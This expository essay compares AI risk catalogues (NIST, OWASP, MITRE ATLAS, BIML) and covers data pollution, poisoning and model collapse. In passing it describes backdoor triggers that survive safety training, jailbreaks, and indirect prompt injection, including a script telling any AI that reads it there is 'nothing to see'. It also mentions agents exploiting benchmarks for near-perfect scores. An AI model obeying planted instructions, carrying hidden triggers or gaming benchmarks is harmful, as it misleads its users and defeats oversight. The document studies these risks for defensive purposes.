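# How generative AI fails without an attacker, and how a full risk catalogue could be built

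## What do lists of attacks on AI cover, and what do they leave out?

Generative artificial intelligence (generative AI) is software, such as chatbots, image generators and coding assistants, that produces new text, images, audio, video or code from patterns it has learned from data. Standards bodies and security groups have published lists of what can go wrong with these systems. Much of that work comes from computer security, where the main concern is how an attacker could break a system. But many failures involve no attacker. A chatbot can give a false answer to an honest question, and an assistant connected to a mailbox can misread a request and delete the wrong messages. Three well-known security lists, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) and the MITRE Corporation, differ considerably in how much they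 cover such failures.

### How a generative system works

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, describes how developers typically build a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind most chatbots. They first train the model on a huge quantity of raw internet text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. This stage, called pre-training, rewards the model for likely text, which is often but not always true. They then fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of good example answers. Finally, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers use its scores as a reward in a last round of training.

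The finished model responds to a prompt. An application's developer usually writes part of the prompt in advance (the system prompt, which might tell the model to act as a concise financial assistant), and the user's words follow. Many applications also search a collection of documents and paste relevant passages into the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model receives all of this as one stream of text, with no separate channels for instructions and data, which matters a lot for security.

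An agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Software runs the model in a loop. At each step, the model's output selects a tool, and the software runs that tool and adds the result to the prompt for the next step.

Several organisations usually share the work of building and deploying a generative AI product. One company trains a general-purpose "foundation" model and either releases it for others to modify or sells access to it. Another fine-tunes the model or builds an application around it, and a bank or hospital may then offer that application to the public. A defect in the foundation model can therefore appear in many products whose makers did not cause it.

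### Harm, risk and attack

A harm is an outcome that damages people, organisations, society or the environment. A risk is a possible harm, weighed by its likelihood and severity. Vassilev and colleagues define risk by much the same two quantities. A failure mode is a way that a system, its makers, its users or its surroundings cause harm.

An attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system break its intended behaviour or reveal protected information. Malicious use is the use of an AI system to harm others, whether or not anyone attacks the system. A fraudster who gets a persuasive letter from a chatbot just by asking for it has used the chatbot maliciously without attacking it. If the chatbot refuses and he tricks it into writing the letter, he has also attacked it.

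### The NIST taxonomy

NIST published its current taxonomy in March 2025 under the number NIST AI 100-2e2025. It sorts attacks along five axes:

- **System type.** Predictive AI classifies things or forecasts values; generative AI produces content.
- **Life-cycle stage.** The attacker strikes during training or after deployment.
- **Goals.** Against generative AI, an attacker may want to make the system unavailable, make it misperform (an "integrity violation"), extract private information, or get around the owner's restrictions on its output. NIST's term for the last of these is misuse enablement.
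- **Capabilities.** The attacker may control some of the training data, the model itself, or documents that the model will read. Some attackers can only send queries.
- **Knowledge.** This runs from full knowledge of the model (a white-box attack) to almost none (black-box).

The classes of attack on generative AI follow from how the systems work. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Vassilev and colleagues describe a practical way to do this. Publishers often distribute a training set as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Poisoned data can teach a model to give bad answers whenever a certain phrase appears, or to drop its safeguards in response to a trigger. An attacker can also publish a ready-made model with a hidden trigger, and researchers have found that such triggers can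 survive later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

Other attacks come after deployment. In a direct prompting attack, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to ignore its restrictions (a "jailbreak") or to extract its system prompt or training data. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read while working for someone else. This is possible because the model does not separate instructions from data. The consequences are worse with an agent, because it can act on the planted instructions.

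This scheme has no obvious place for a failure without an attacker. Three of the five axes describe the attacker, and the life-cycle axis records when the attacker strikes. If a chatbot simply gets something wrong, there is no attacker whose goal, capability or level of knowledge could be entered. Vassilev and colleagues note that flaws in design and implementation can cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy", but they put those flaws out of scope.

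The lead author made the same distinction in a talk that spring. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, divides AI risk into "adversarial" risk and "inherent" risk, which includes errors and hallucinations (false or invented statements that a model presents as fact). On his slide, he refers inherent risks to other standards, but the one he names is a guide to secure software development, which seems poorly suited to hallucinations. NIST also publishes a separate risk profile for generative AI.

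### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP is a non-profit foundation best known for short ranked lists of software security problems. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on August 3, 2026, and describes it as a guide to the most critical security risks. Its ten entries, in order, are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how applications store and search documents for the model), and improper output handling.

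Several of these need no attacker, despite the word "security", and misinformation is the clearest example. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the 2026 definition of misinformation is incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a person's decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. The causes include hallucinations, ambiguous prompts and biased data.

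The previous edition was more explicit. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* describes a company that offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure it is accurate enough. Patients are harmed and the company loses a lawsuit. The entry says this failure did not require a malicious attacker, yet lists it under "Example Attack Scenarios". It also cites a real case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed travellers and the airline lost in court. In an older version of the list, OWASP's *LLM09* was called "Overreliance" and emphasised people or systems trusting false output without checking it, which is a failure in how people use the model as much as in the model itself.

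Excessive agency can also cause harm without an attacker. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as a vulnerability that lets damaging actions follow from a model's "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs", whatever made the model malfunction. Only manipulated outputs imply an attacker. OWASP's common triggers include hallucinations caused by harmless but badly written prompts, and models that perform poorly. The developer makes the underlying mistake by giving the agent more tools, permissions or independence than the job needs.

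Even the entries that sound most like attacks can include some accidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine, sensitive information disclosure typically starts when users accidentally put confidential data into a model, which later exposes it to others. Prompt injection, according to the same article, can come from a legitimate user whose input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

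The 2026 edition was also the first to compare practitioners' votes with incident data. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the document, reports that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. Because the vote counts for more, misinformation rose only from ninth place to seventh.

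Prompt injection came first in the vote, but on incidents alone it would have missed the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if prompt injection did less damage than practitioners fear. Misinformation's high rank in the incident records is striking, because it needs no attacker and vulnerability databases exist to record flaws in software. However, those databases are a poor guide to how often ordinary users get false answers.

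### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an entry in the technology consultancy's guide, describes it as a knowledge base of adversarial tactics and techniques. ATLAS is closer to NIST's taxonomy than to OWASP's list, but it is organised by the stages of an attack. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a tactic is the adversary's goal at one stage, a technique is a method of reaching that goal, and the entries link to defensive measures and case studies.

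One of those cases, an ATLAS report retold by Vassilev and colleagues, shows the level of detail. Someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family through a popular virus-sharing platform. The VirusTotal threat intelligence service, which learned from new submissions, began to misclassify that ransomware.

ATLAS is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. EC-Council, a security training body, later reported 16 tactics, 170 techniques and 57 case studies, though some of the increase may come from counting sub-techniques. Each technique now has a maturity grade that shows the evidence behind it, for instance that it has worked in a research setting. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) announced a filter for these grades and a move to monthly updates.

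This helps someone decide which attacks to prepare for first. But ATLAS is organized around adversaries' actions, so adding more entries will not make it cover failures that have no adversary.

### One false answer, four causes

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether two common medicines are safe to take together. The chatbot wrongly says yes, and the patient falls ill. The wrong answer could have come about in at least four different ways.

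One case is data poisoning because it was deliberate. An attacker bought a lapsed health domain that appeared on a list of training sources and filled it with false claims about drug interactions.

Alternatively, an earlier chatbot made the mistake, a website published it in good faith, and a developer later collected that page as training data. This is recursive pollution, in which flawed model output returns to the data that later models learn from, with no intent to harm. The page might contain the same false sentence as the attacker's page, word for word.

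A false output may come from improper use rather than from the training data. Improper use means using a system, without intent to harm, for a purpose it was not designed or tested for. For example, a clinic might offer patients a general-purpose chatbot for diagnosis when nobody has tested it on medical questions. Models also sometimes produce false sentences even when the training data are sound and the system has passed tests for that use.

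| Cause of the false answer | Did anyone intend harm? | Where a place exists for it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Yes | NIST, OWASP and ATLAS |
| Polluted data | No | OWASP, as misinformation |
| Untested chatbot used for diagnosis | No | OWASP, as misinformation |
| Plain error | No | OWASP, as misinformation |

Of the four cases, only the poisoning is an attack. The patient is equally ill in every case and could not tell from the answer which one had occurred. A hospital that worked through NIST's taxonomy or ATLAS would have prepared only for the poisoning. OWASP's list has a heading that covers the other three, but that heading describes the result and does not separate the causes.

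The causes matter because they need different remedies. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that the publisher of a dataset post a cryptographic hash of each item, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content. A developer who checks the hashes will notice that the attacker has replaced the health page. The polluted page will pass the check, because it is still what its publisher put there. Improper use calls for testing before deployment or a decision not to deploy. Plain error calls for another remedy, such as comparing each answer with a reliable drug database.

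### Is a narrow list a fault?

There are good reasons to keep lists of attacks separate. Unlike an ordinary error, an adversary looks for the weakest point and changes method when a defence goes up. Defenders therefore need to know what attackers want, what they can reach and how much they know, all of which NIST's axes record. The subject is also large enough already. Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,354 references on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

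OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, from a sister project to the Top 10, defines security as preventing unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. A wrong answer from an unaltered model to an authorised user is none of these, so a security list based on that definition does not have to include it. NIST openly states this limit in its executive summary.

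A team that treats such a list as complete may deal with every entry and conclude that its system is safe, when it has only dealt with the ways that someone might attack it. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group on machine learning security, has also criticised attack lists. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University had earlier raised a more fundamental objection: it questioned whether security covers only attacks and not other failures.

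NIST (2019) published a draft taxonomy, NISTIR 8269, for public comment. SEI's *Comments on NIST IR 8269* argue that a system can be secure only relative to a security policy, which states what the system must protect. Their example is a model that counts the people in a video frame and can save a small image of each one. One copy of the model helps guard a door where everyone must show a badge and enter a PIN. Another counts customers waiting in a pharmacy, where the policy protects the customers' identities and requires image saving to stay off.

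Suppose the model tends to miss people in winter hats. At the door this is a security problem, because a person in a hat could slip in behind a colleague. In the pharmacy it only makes the count less accurate, even if an adversary designs a special hat to fool the model. SEI concludes that the intentions of the person in the hat don't determine whether an outcome is a security violation. A violation can also happen without an attack, as when a pharmacy employee breaks the policy by leaving the image-saving feature on by mistake.

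SEI's scheme still includes intent, but only in its definition of "attack". Following a standard internet glossary, SEI defines an attack as an intentional act to evade security services and violate a policy. An attack can therefore fail to cause a violation, and violations can also happen when no one has attacked the system.

NIST replaced the 2019 draft with a new document in 2023, and the 2025 edition covers some of what SEI found missing, notably the adversary's goals. But NIST and SEI continue to differ on intent. The 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, still defines an integrity violation for predictive systems as a "deliberate interference".

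SEI also found that the draft had no label for an attack in which an adversary tampers with the data used to monitor a model in use, so that a failing model looks healthy. The draft did have a label for the reverse, in which a healthy model looks as if it is failing and its owner wastes money on retraining. SEI warned that an unacknowledged gap may lead people to underestimate their risk, and NIST's 2025 statement of scope partly addresses that concern.

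Under SEI's argument, whether an error is a security matter depends on the organization's policy. If a clinic's policy requires that patients receive correct information about drug interactions, a chatbot's false answer violates it whether the cause was poisoning, pollution, improper use or plain error. If the policy protects only patients' records, the false answer doesn't violate it, even if an attacker planted it.

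## How did security engineers come to list risks that need no attacker?

SEI would let an organisation's policy decide whether an error is a security problem. By contrast, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) put errors on its risk lists because its members think a fragile system is easy to attack. They therefore look for any bad engineering, whether or not an attacker has found a way to exploit it yet.

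Gary McGraw, who co-founded BIML in 2019, spent most of his career on the security of ordinary software. He told Rik Farrow in an interview for the computing association USENIX that he had worked on neural networks as a student in the 1980s. When he retired, he began reading recent papers to see what had changed, and decided that the people building deep neural networks knew nothing about security.

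*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) compares machine learning security with software security in the mid-1990s. Hackers then exposed one bug after another, the press covered each exploit, and companies fixed the bugs one at a time without asking why their software had so many. This became known as "penetrate and patch". Security improved once engineers started asking how to build secure software in the first place.

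Architectural risk analysis came out of that change. A reviewer goes through a system's design component by component and asks what could go wrong at each, ideally while the engineers are still building it. The resulting list may include risks that no attacker has ever exploited. McGraw and colleagues hold that "No system that is unreliable and fragile can be secure," and they accept that many of their risks have as much to do with solid engineering as with attacks.

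### Nine places to look

McGraw and colleagues drew a diagram of a generic machine learning system with nine components, from raw data to output. To show that real systems fit the diagram, they mapped Google's neural translation model onto it. The table pairs each part of that system with one risk from their list.

| Component | In Google's translation model | One risk at this point | Attacker needed? |
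|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data in the world | Wikipedia, news sites, Google's own data | The system's published output returns as raw data | No |
| Dataset assembly | Pairing sentences and splitting words into pieces | Converting the text strips the accents from Spanish | No |
| Datasets | Training set and test set | The test set covers only part of what the model learned | No |
| Learning algorithm | Neural networks that read one language and write another | Training on a supposedly identical chip gives different results | No |
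| Evaluation | A standard score for translation quality | The evaluation data do not resemble real use | No |
| Inputs | A sentence to translate | Someone alters an input slightly to force an error | Yes |
| Model | Millions of learned parameters | A borrowed model hides unwanted behaviour (a Trojan) | Yes |
| Inference algorithm | The service behind Google Translate | Engineers rely on a system that nobody understands | No |
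| Outputs | The translated sentence | Someone changes the output before it reaches the reader | Yes |

The reviewer asks fairly ordinary questions about each component. For raw data, one question is whether the data contain anything that would let the model get the right answer for the wrong reason. McGraw and colleagues imagine an image classifier that learns from photographs together with the camera's metadata. If the dog pictures are all high-resolution stock photos and the cat pictures are mostly Facebook memes, the model may learn to sort by metadata and ignore the animals. Nobody intended this, and a test set from the same two sources wouldn't reveal it, because the shortcut would work there too.

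The three data components account for 28 of the risks and the learning algorithm for 11, which fits the group's view that data matter more to security than the algorithm does. Another ten risks are "system-wide", which means they appear only between components or when a larger system uses the output. For example, a model's guess may enter a database and later be treated as fact, or users may start to ignore a model that raises too many false alarms. McGraw and colleagues count 78 risks in all, but their list has 79 entries because two inference risks share a number.

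### Attackers and design flaws

McGraw and colleagues divide their ten most important risks into those that come from an attacker's deliberate actions and those that come from an intrinsic design flaw, which they say emerges "when engineers with good intentions screw things up".

In 2020 attacks still dominated the ranking. The top five risks were adversarial examples (inputs with small malicious changes), data poisoning, manipulation of systems that keep learning while in use, attacks through a borrowed base model, and extraction of confidential training data. Tampering with output came tenth. The four risks in between were untrustworthy data, irreproducible results, overfitting and faulty encoding of data, all of which can do damage without an attacker.

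Overfitting shows why the group kept both kinds of risk on one list. An overfit model has largely memorised its training examples, so it does badly on anything new and gives honest users wrong answers. It is also easier to attack, because an attacker can fool it by changing a training example only slightly. Engineers who fix the overfitting deal with both problems.

The analysis also includes a short taxonomy of six types of attack, classified by whether the attacker manipulates or extracts something and whether the target is the data, the inputs or the model. But McGraw and colleagues describe an attack as a coordinated exploit of a set of risks, so the risks come first. A reviewer who started from known attacks would find only the flaws those attacks use.

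### How two minor entries rose to the top

BIML published a second analysis, this time of large language models, on January 24, 2024. The group's summary, reproduced in jmason.ie's blog post *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024), gives a total of 81 risks and a new top ten. BIML presents the work as an adaptation of its original 78 risks. Two of the leading risks closely resemble entries from 2020 that had received little attention.

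One of these was "looping", the eighth of thirteen risks listed under raw data, in which a model's output later returns as input to the same model. McGraw and colleagues gave the example of Google Translate, which reportedly learned in its early days from web pages it had translated itself. They call this a rumour in one place and treat it as fact in another, so the evidence is thin. They advised looking for loops in the data and avoiding them, and warned that loops can arise unnoticed when a system both learns from public data and publishes its output.

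By 2024 the risk was called recursive pollution and came first on the list. Decipher's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’* describes a risk broader than looping, because bad output returns to other models as well as to the one that produced it. A company that runs one translation service can try to recognise its own translations, but a developer who collects text from the whole web has to recognise the output of every such service. McGraw told Farrow that any such collection made after 2021 is "pretty suspect".

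The other entry was "improper re-use", a risk to the model component. Developers often adapt an existing model to a new task, and McGraw and colleagues warned that the new task may lie outside the model's intended use. They asked anyone who publishes a model to describe precisely what it does. In the 2020 top ten, this risk appears only as a cross-reference under "transfer learning attack", whose definition covers a base model that an attacker has compromised or that is "otherwise unsuitable". An honest mistake therefore appears under the heading of an attack, much as OWASP later put its medical chatbot example under attack scenarios.

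It appears in the 2024 list as "improper use". McGraw associates it with "extreme faith" as well as with adapting models, so anyone who trusts a chatbot with the wrong job can now make the mistake, not only developers. Farrow suggested medicine as an example because medicine isn't word prediction, and McGraw agreed. This leaves open whether word prediction really rules out medical use.

### The 2024 top ten

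The interview with Farrow covers seven of the ten. The table's last column applies BIML's distinction between attacks and design flaws to each.

| Risk | In plain terms | Attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive pollution | Models learn from the flawed output of earlier models | No |
| Data debt | The training data contain errors and junk that nobody has checked | No |
| Improper use | People use a model for a job it does not suit | No |
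| Prompt manipulation | A user words a request so as to get around the model's restrictions | Yes |
| Poison in the data | Someone plants false or harmful material in the training data | Yes |
| Data ownership | The model learned from, and may reproduce, other people's work | Not for the legal dispute; yes for deliberate extraction |
| Encoding integrity | The conversion of data into a form the model can use distorts them | No |

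Attacks no longer lead the ranking. In BIML's press release *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* (2024), McGraw names recursive pollution and data debt as the two biggest risks, and neither needs an attacker.

Data debt results from the size of training sets. Developers have trained LLMs on much of the internet, which is far more text than anyone can check, and much of the junk in it is difficult or impossible to remove. McGraw doesn't think a small, clean collection would solve this. When Farrow proposed training a model on Virginia law alone, McGraw replied that every case ever written down would still be far too little, "a data puddle". He also said nobody knew how small a training set could be before a model stopped working well.

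In the 2020 analysis, encoding was mostly a matter of choices engineers made, such as which metadata to keep. The later analysis covers LLMs, which build their own internal representation of text during training, so a reviewer has fewer human decisions to inspect. McGraw expects that representation to differ from anything a person would have designed.

The word "poison" is less precise than the table suggests. In 2020 poisoning meant deliberate manipulation by an attacker. In the 2024 press release, however, McGraw speaks of training data full of "poison, garbage, nonsense, and noise", and in the interview he calls the internet forum 4chan a poisonous ingredient. A developer can collect 4chan posts without an attacker being involved. A catalogue that used "poison" for both cases would not distinguish an attack from a careless choice of data.

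### Risks that users inherit

Of the 81 risks, 23 (28 per cent) lie inside what BIML calls the black box, the foundation model as its maker delivers it. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape Risks* (2024) likewise traces more than a quarter of the risks to a lack of visibility into the model.

The model's maker has already made many decisions by the time a customer sees the product. It has chosen the sources of training data, how to clean that data, the examples for fine-tuning, and the people who judge the model's answers. It may also have written hidden instructions that shape every conversation. With each decision, the maker manages some risks well or badly, and the customer usually learns about none of these decisions. McGraw complained to Decipher that the makers just say, "Here's the box."

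A clinic whose chatbot gives a patient false advice about two medicines can test the chatbot and check its answers, but it can't find out whether the model learned from a polluted health page or remove that page from the training data. Building its own model isn't realistic. McGraw told Farrow that training GPT-4 had cost about $63 million, almost all of it for computing, and that another published figure put the average cost of an LLM at $100 million or more. BIML adds that a few companies now restrict access to much of the data. The clinic can't easily compare existing foundation models either, since BIML found no useful metrics for doing so.

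BIML concludes that governments should regulate the makers of foundation models before the companies that use them. The 2024 analysis pairs each of the 23 risks with a suggestion for regulators. McGraw compares the basic requirement to a food label. The maker would state what data went into the model and how it fine-tuned it. A customer could then ask why a particular source was included.

The case for putting the duty on the maker is strong where only the maker can act. The clinic could also learn something useful from a label, such as whether the data date from before or after chatbots began to fill the web, but not which pages were wrong. If the data are too large to check, as BIML says, the maker doesn't know which ones are wrong either. McGraw conceded to Farrow that a list of sources wouldn't explain how a model works, though he thought it much better than nothing.

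Secrecy is only part of the problem. McGraw told TechTarget, an IT news publisher, that the risks are present in open-source and closed models, and in small and large ones. Outsiders can inspect an open-source model, but someone still has to fix it.

### Why passing a test does not make a system secure

In penetration testing, a company pays experts to try to break into its system. AI developers do something similar when they "red team" a model by trying to provoke forbidden output. McGraw says, "You cannot pen test your way to security." Testers who succeed have shown that the system is insecure, but if they fail, they have shown only that the attacks they tried did not work.

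His example is a chatbot that refused to talk like a pirate until he told it to pretend to be Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. A developer can block that trick, but there are countless other ways to word the same request, and no test can include them all.

McGraw directs this argument at governments. He was angry when the White House backed a public exercise in which hackers at the DEF CON conference would attack AI models. He also accused NIST of believing that a new system can be declared secure if the known attacks fail against it. That seems unfair to NIST's taxonomy, which organises attacks and doesn't have to be read as a test of whether a system is secure. BIML was more positive in its own 2020 analysis, which called an earlier NIST draft a helpful guide to the literature.

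BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) extends the argument to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Once a benchmark is public, its questions can leak into training data. BIML also cites UC Berkeley research that found eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited to get near-perfect scores without completing any tasks. Even a model that fairly earns a high score on security tasks may still be insecure itself. BIML compares AI security in 2026 with software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on penetration testing and one common type of bug.

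Software companies eventually moved on to reviewing code and designs, and then to assessing how they build software. BIML thinks AI will probably follow the same path, though it expects no single measure of security to result. The security writer Bruce Schneier called BIML's report a good one in *On AI Security* (2026).

The argument is convincing about attackers, but it has two limits. First, design reviews cannot prove security either. A reviewer may miss risks, and McGraw and colleagues warn that following their design principles guarantees nothing. Second, the argument is weaker for accidents, because honest users don't search for the one input that testers missed, as an attacker does. If a clinic tests a chatbot on a large sample of the questions its patients actually ask, the error rate is a reasonable guide to how often those patients will meet errors. The main danger then is that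 the test data don't resemble real use, a risk the 2020 analysis already lists under evaluation.

### A ranking without measurements

Neither top ten is based on measured frequency. McGraw and colleagues present the 2020 ranking as what they "believe" are the top risks, and BIML uses similar language for the 2024 one. Recursive pollution therefore moved to first place because a small group's judgement changed. That judgement may well be sound, but it isn't evidence that pollution causes more harm than prompt manipulation.

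OWASP's experience is a reason for caution about expert rankings, since its practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom while it ranked near the top in the incident data. But incident counts would not settle BIML's ranking either. A polluted page that slightly lowers a model's quality two years later is unlikely to lead to an incident report. For risks like this, expert judgement may be the only guide until somebody runs an experiment.

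The component diagram has limits too, since it shows only one system. McGraw and colleagues recorded the feedback loop three times, under raw data, inputs and outputs, because it touches all three. But much of the loop runs outside the system, through websites that publish the output and other companies that collect it. A reviewer can see where the loop leaves the system and where it returns, but not what happens in between.

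People are also hard to place on a system diagram. The system-wide risks include some human behaviour, such as trusting a model too much or giving up on a good one after a few mistakes, but the analysis still tends to focus on attackers. The danger listed under overconfidence is that careless users are less likely to notice an attack, though the more obvious danger is that they will act on a wrong answer. A diagram of one system also wouldn't prompt a reviewer to ask what happens if every hospital in a region relies on the same model.

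### Is pollution worse than poisoning?

McGraw later made his vocabulary more exact. In CSO Online's *Poisoned truth* (2026), he says that pollution and poisoning differ only in intent. Pollution here means any training material that happens to be wrong, whether or not a model produced it. PulseAugur's *AI security experts debate recursive data pollution vs. poisoning threats* reproduces a social media post in which BIML says that pollution, especially when it becomes recursive, is worse for AI security than poisoning.

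If "worse" means more common, BIML has some support. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO Online that the main problem for companies today is bad data hygiene, because they feed their AI systems old manuals, drafts and databases that contradict each other. He also said that most examples of poisoning are still demonstrations. But these are experts' impressions, and successful poisoning is hard to detect, which may partly explain the shortage of confirmed cases. Lee's examples are also mostly stale documents written by people, so they count as pollution but not as the recursive kind.

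One attack reported in the same article is a doubtful example of poisoning. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike described a malicious script with a line telling any AI that read it that there was nothing to see. The attacker expected an analyst to paste the script into a chatbot and ask what it did. In NIST's terms this is an indirect prompt injection, because the line misleads a trained model without changing what any model learned.

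Poisoning is arguably worse than pollution if "worse" means more damaging in a single case. A poisoner can choose the subject, the false answer and sometimes the phrase that triggers it, whereas pollution occurs wherever people and models make mistakes. CSO Online cites research by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that as few as 250 malicious documents could poison LLMs of any size.

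BIML's best argument is that recursive pollution could continue for as long as developers collect text that models generate, whereas a poisoning campaign needs someone to carry it out. McGraw compares it to the feedback from a guitar too close to its amplifier, which gets louder each time the sound goes round. He told CSO Online that the content becomes "even more wrong" on each pass. Experiments can test this claim, and for evidence McGraw referred Farrow to a paper by Shumailov on what repeated training of this kind does to a model.

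## What happens when models are trained on the output of models?

McGraw's comparison with guitar feedback fits some experiments but not others, depending mainly on whether developers keep the old data. Quality falls with each generation when a model is trained only on the output of the one before it. If developers keep the original data and add model output to it, the damage is much smaller and often levels off. Researchers call this damage model collapse, although they disagree about what counts as collapse.

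In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) define model collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, a model loses rare cases, or the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. Like recursive pollution in general, model collapse can happen without an attacker.

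### Three sources of error

Model 0 learns from human-made data and generates a dataset. Model 1 learns from that dataset and generates another, and so on. Each new dataset may also include some of the original data or some of the previous dataset. Shumailov and colleagues prove their main results for the harshest case, in which all the training data comes from the newest model.

Most of the error comes from finite samples. A finite dataset leaves out some of what the model could have produced, so the next model cannot learn it. Infinitely large datasets would remove this error.

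Models are also limited in what they can represent. Suppose the data are the heights of adults and toddlers, and the model can only fit a single bell curve. The curve will peak somewhere in between, so the model will mostly produce heights typical of eight-year-olds, although the data contain none. More data wouldn't help. On its own, this error is introduced only once, because the first model's output follows a single bell curve, which the next model can fit perfectly.

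Finally, a training procedure may favour some solutions over others or aim at a slightly wrong objective, and it will then miss the best model even with unlimited data. The three errors can offset one another, but Shumailov and colleagues expect them to build up more often than not. A more flexible model, for instance, can represent the data better but also copy its noise more closely.

### Two small calculations

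Suppose 1% of a model's sentences about a medicine mention a rare side effect, and the next model learns from 100 of those sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the side effect is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens and the next model copies the frequencies in its data, it will give the side effect a probability of zero, and no later model will mention it.

The side effect may also survive and become more common by chance, with two or three mentions in the next sample. Its average frequency over many repetitions of the experiment therefore stays at 1%. But once its frequency reaches zero, it can't recover. Shumailov and colleagues show that a loop of this kind must end with one item filling the whole dataset, and that each item's chance of being that item equals its original probability. So the side effect has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing and a 1% chance of becoming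 the only thing the model produces.

With a larger sample of 1,000 sentences, the chance of losing the side effect in one generation falls to about 0.004%. But a larger collection also contains rarer facts, and a fact that appears only once is about as likely to be lost from a trillion words as from a hundred. This calculation probably overstates how fast real language models lose facts, because they can produce sentences that were not in their data, though this ability also lets them make up false facts.

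The other calculation shows how variety shrinks. We draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve), fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeat. Maximum likelihood measures the spread of the numbers around their own average, which always lies a little closer to them than the true average does. Each fit therefore keeps, on average, 99% of the variance, the usual measure of spread. After 50 generations, an average of about 61% of the original variance (0.99^50) is left.

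The standard correction is to divide by 99 instead of 100. Shumailov and colleagues use the corrected estimate in their theorem, and the variance still shrinks to zero with probability one. The correction makes the average change zero, but the changes multiply, so a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original. Most runs lose variance, while a few end up with a very large variance that keeps the average from falling. With 100 numbers per generation, the median run has lost roughly 40% of its variance after 50 generations, even with the correction.

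*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should judge collapse by what is likely to happen in a single run, because a developer trains one sequence of large models and can't average over thousands of runs.

### The experiment with a language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They measured perplexity, which is roughly how many words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, lowered the model's perplexity on that kind of text from 115 to 34.

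They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. They trained the next generation on these continuations, which formed a dataset as large as the original. They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds.

When the later training sets contained none of the original text, perplexity on real text rose from 20 to 28. (The main text gives a figure of 34 earlier and does not explain why the starting value here is 20.) Performance got only slightly worse when the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data at each generation.

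The sample outputs look worse than the averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the original model continued with a muddled paragraph about architecture. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Over the generations, more of the output was text to which the original model would have given a high probability, but the number of very strange sentences also grew. The researchers suspected that repetition might be the cause, but perplexity doubled when they penalised it.

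This experiment shows that the loop does damage, but it is limited evidence about commercial models. The model was small, the researchers fine-tuned it instead of training it from scratch, and even the late generations did far better than the model had before fine-tuning. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations and so removes unusual text even before any sampling error. Most importantly, they kept none of the original text in the case with the worst results.

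### Replacing old data or adding to them

Developers don't usually throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement with accumulation, in which each model learns from the original data plus the output of every earlier model. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The table shows the loss (lower is again better) for the smallest, a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters.

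| Training data for each new model | Generation 1 | Generation 4 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Latest output only, but more of it each time | 1.82 | 2.18 | Not given |
| Latest output only, generated with less randomness | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Original data plus all output so far | 1.82 | 1.74 | Not given |

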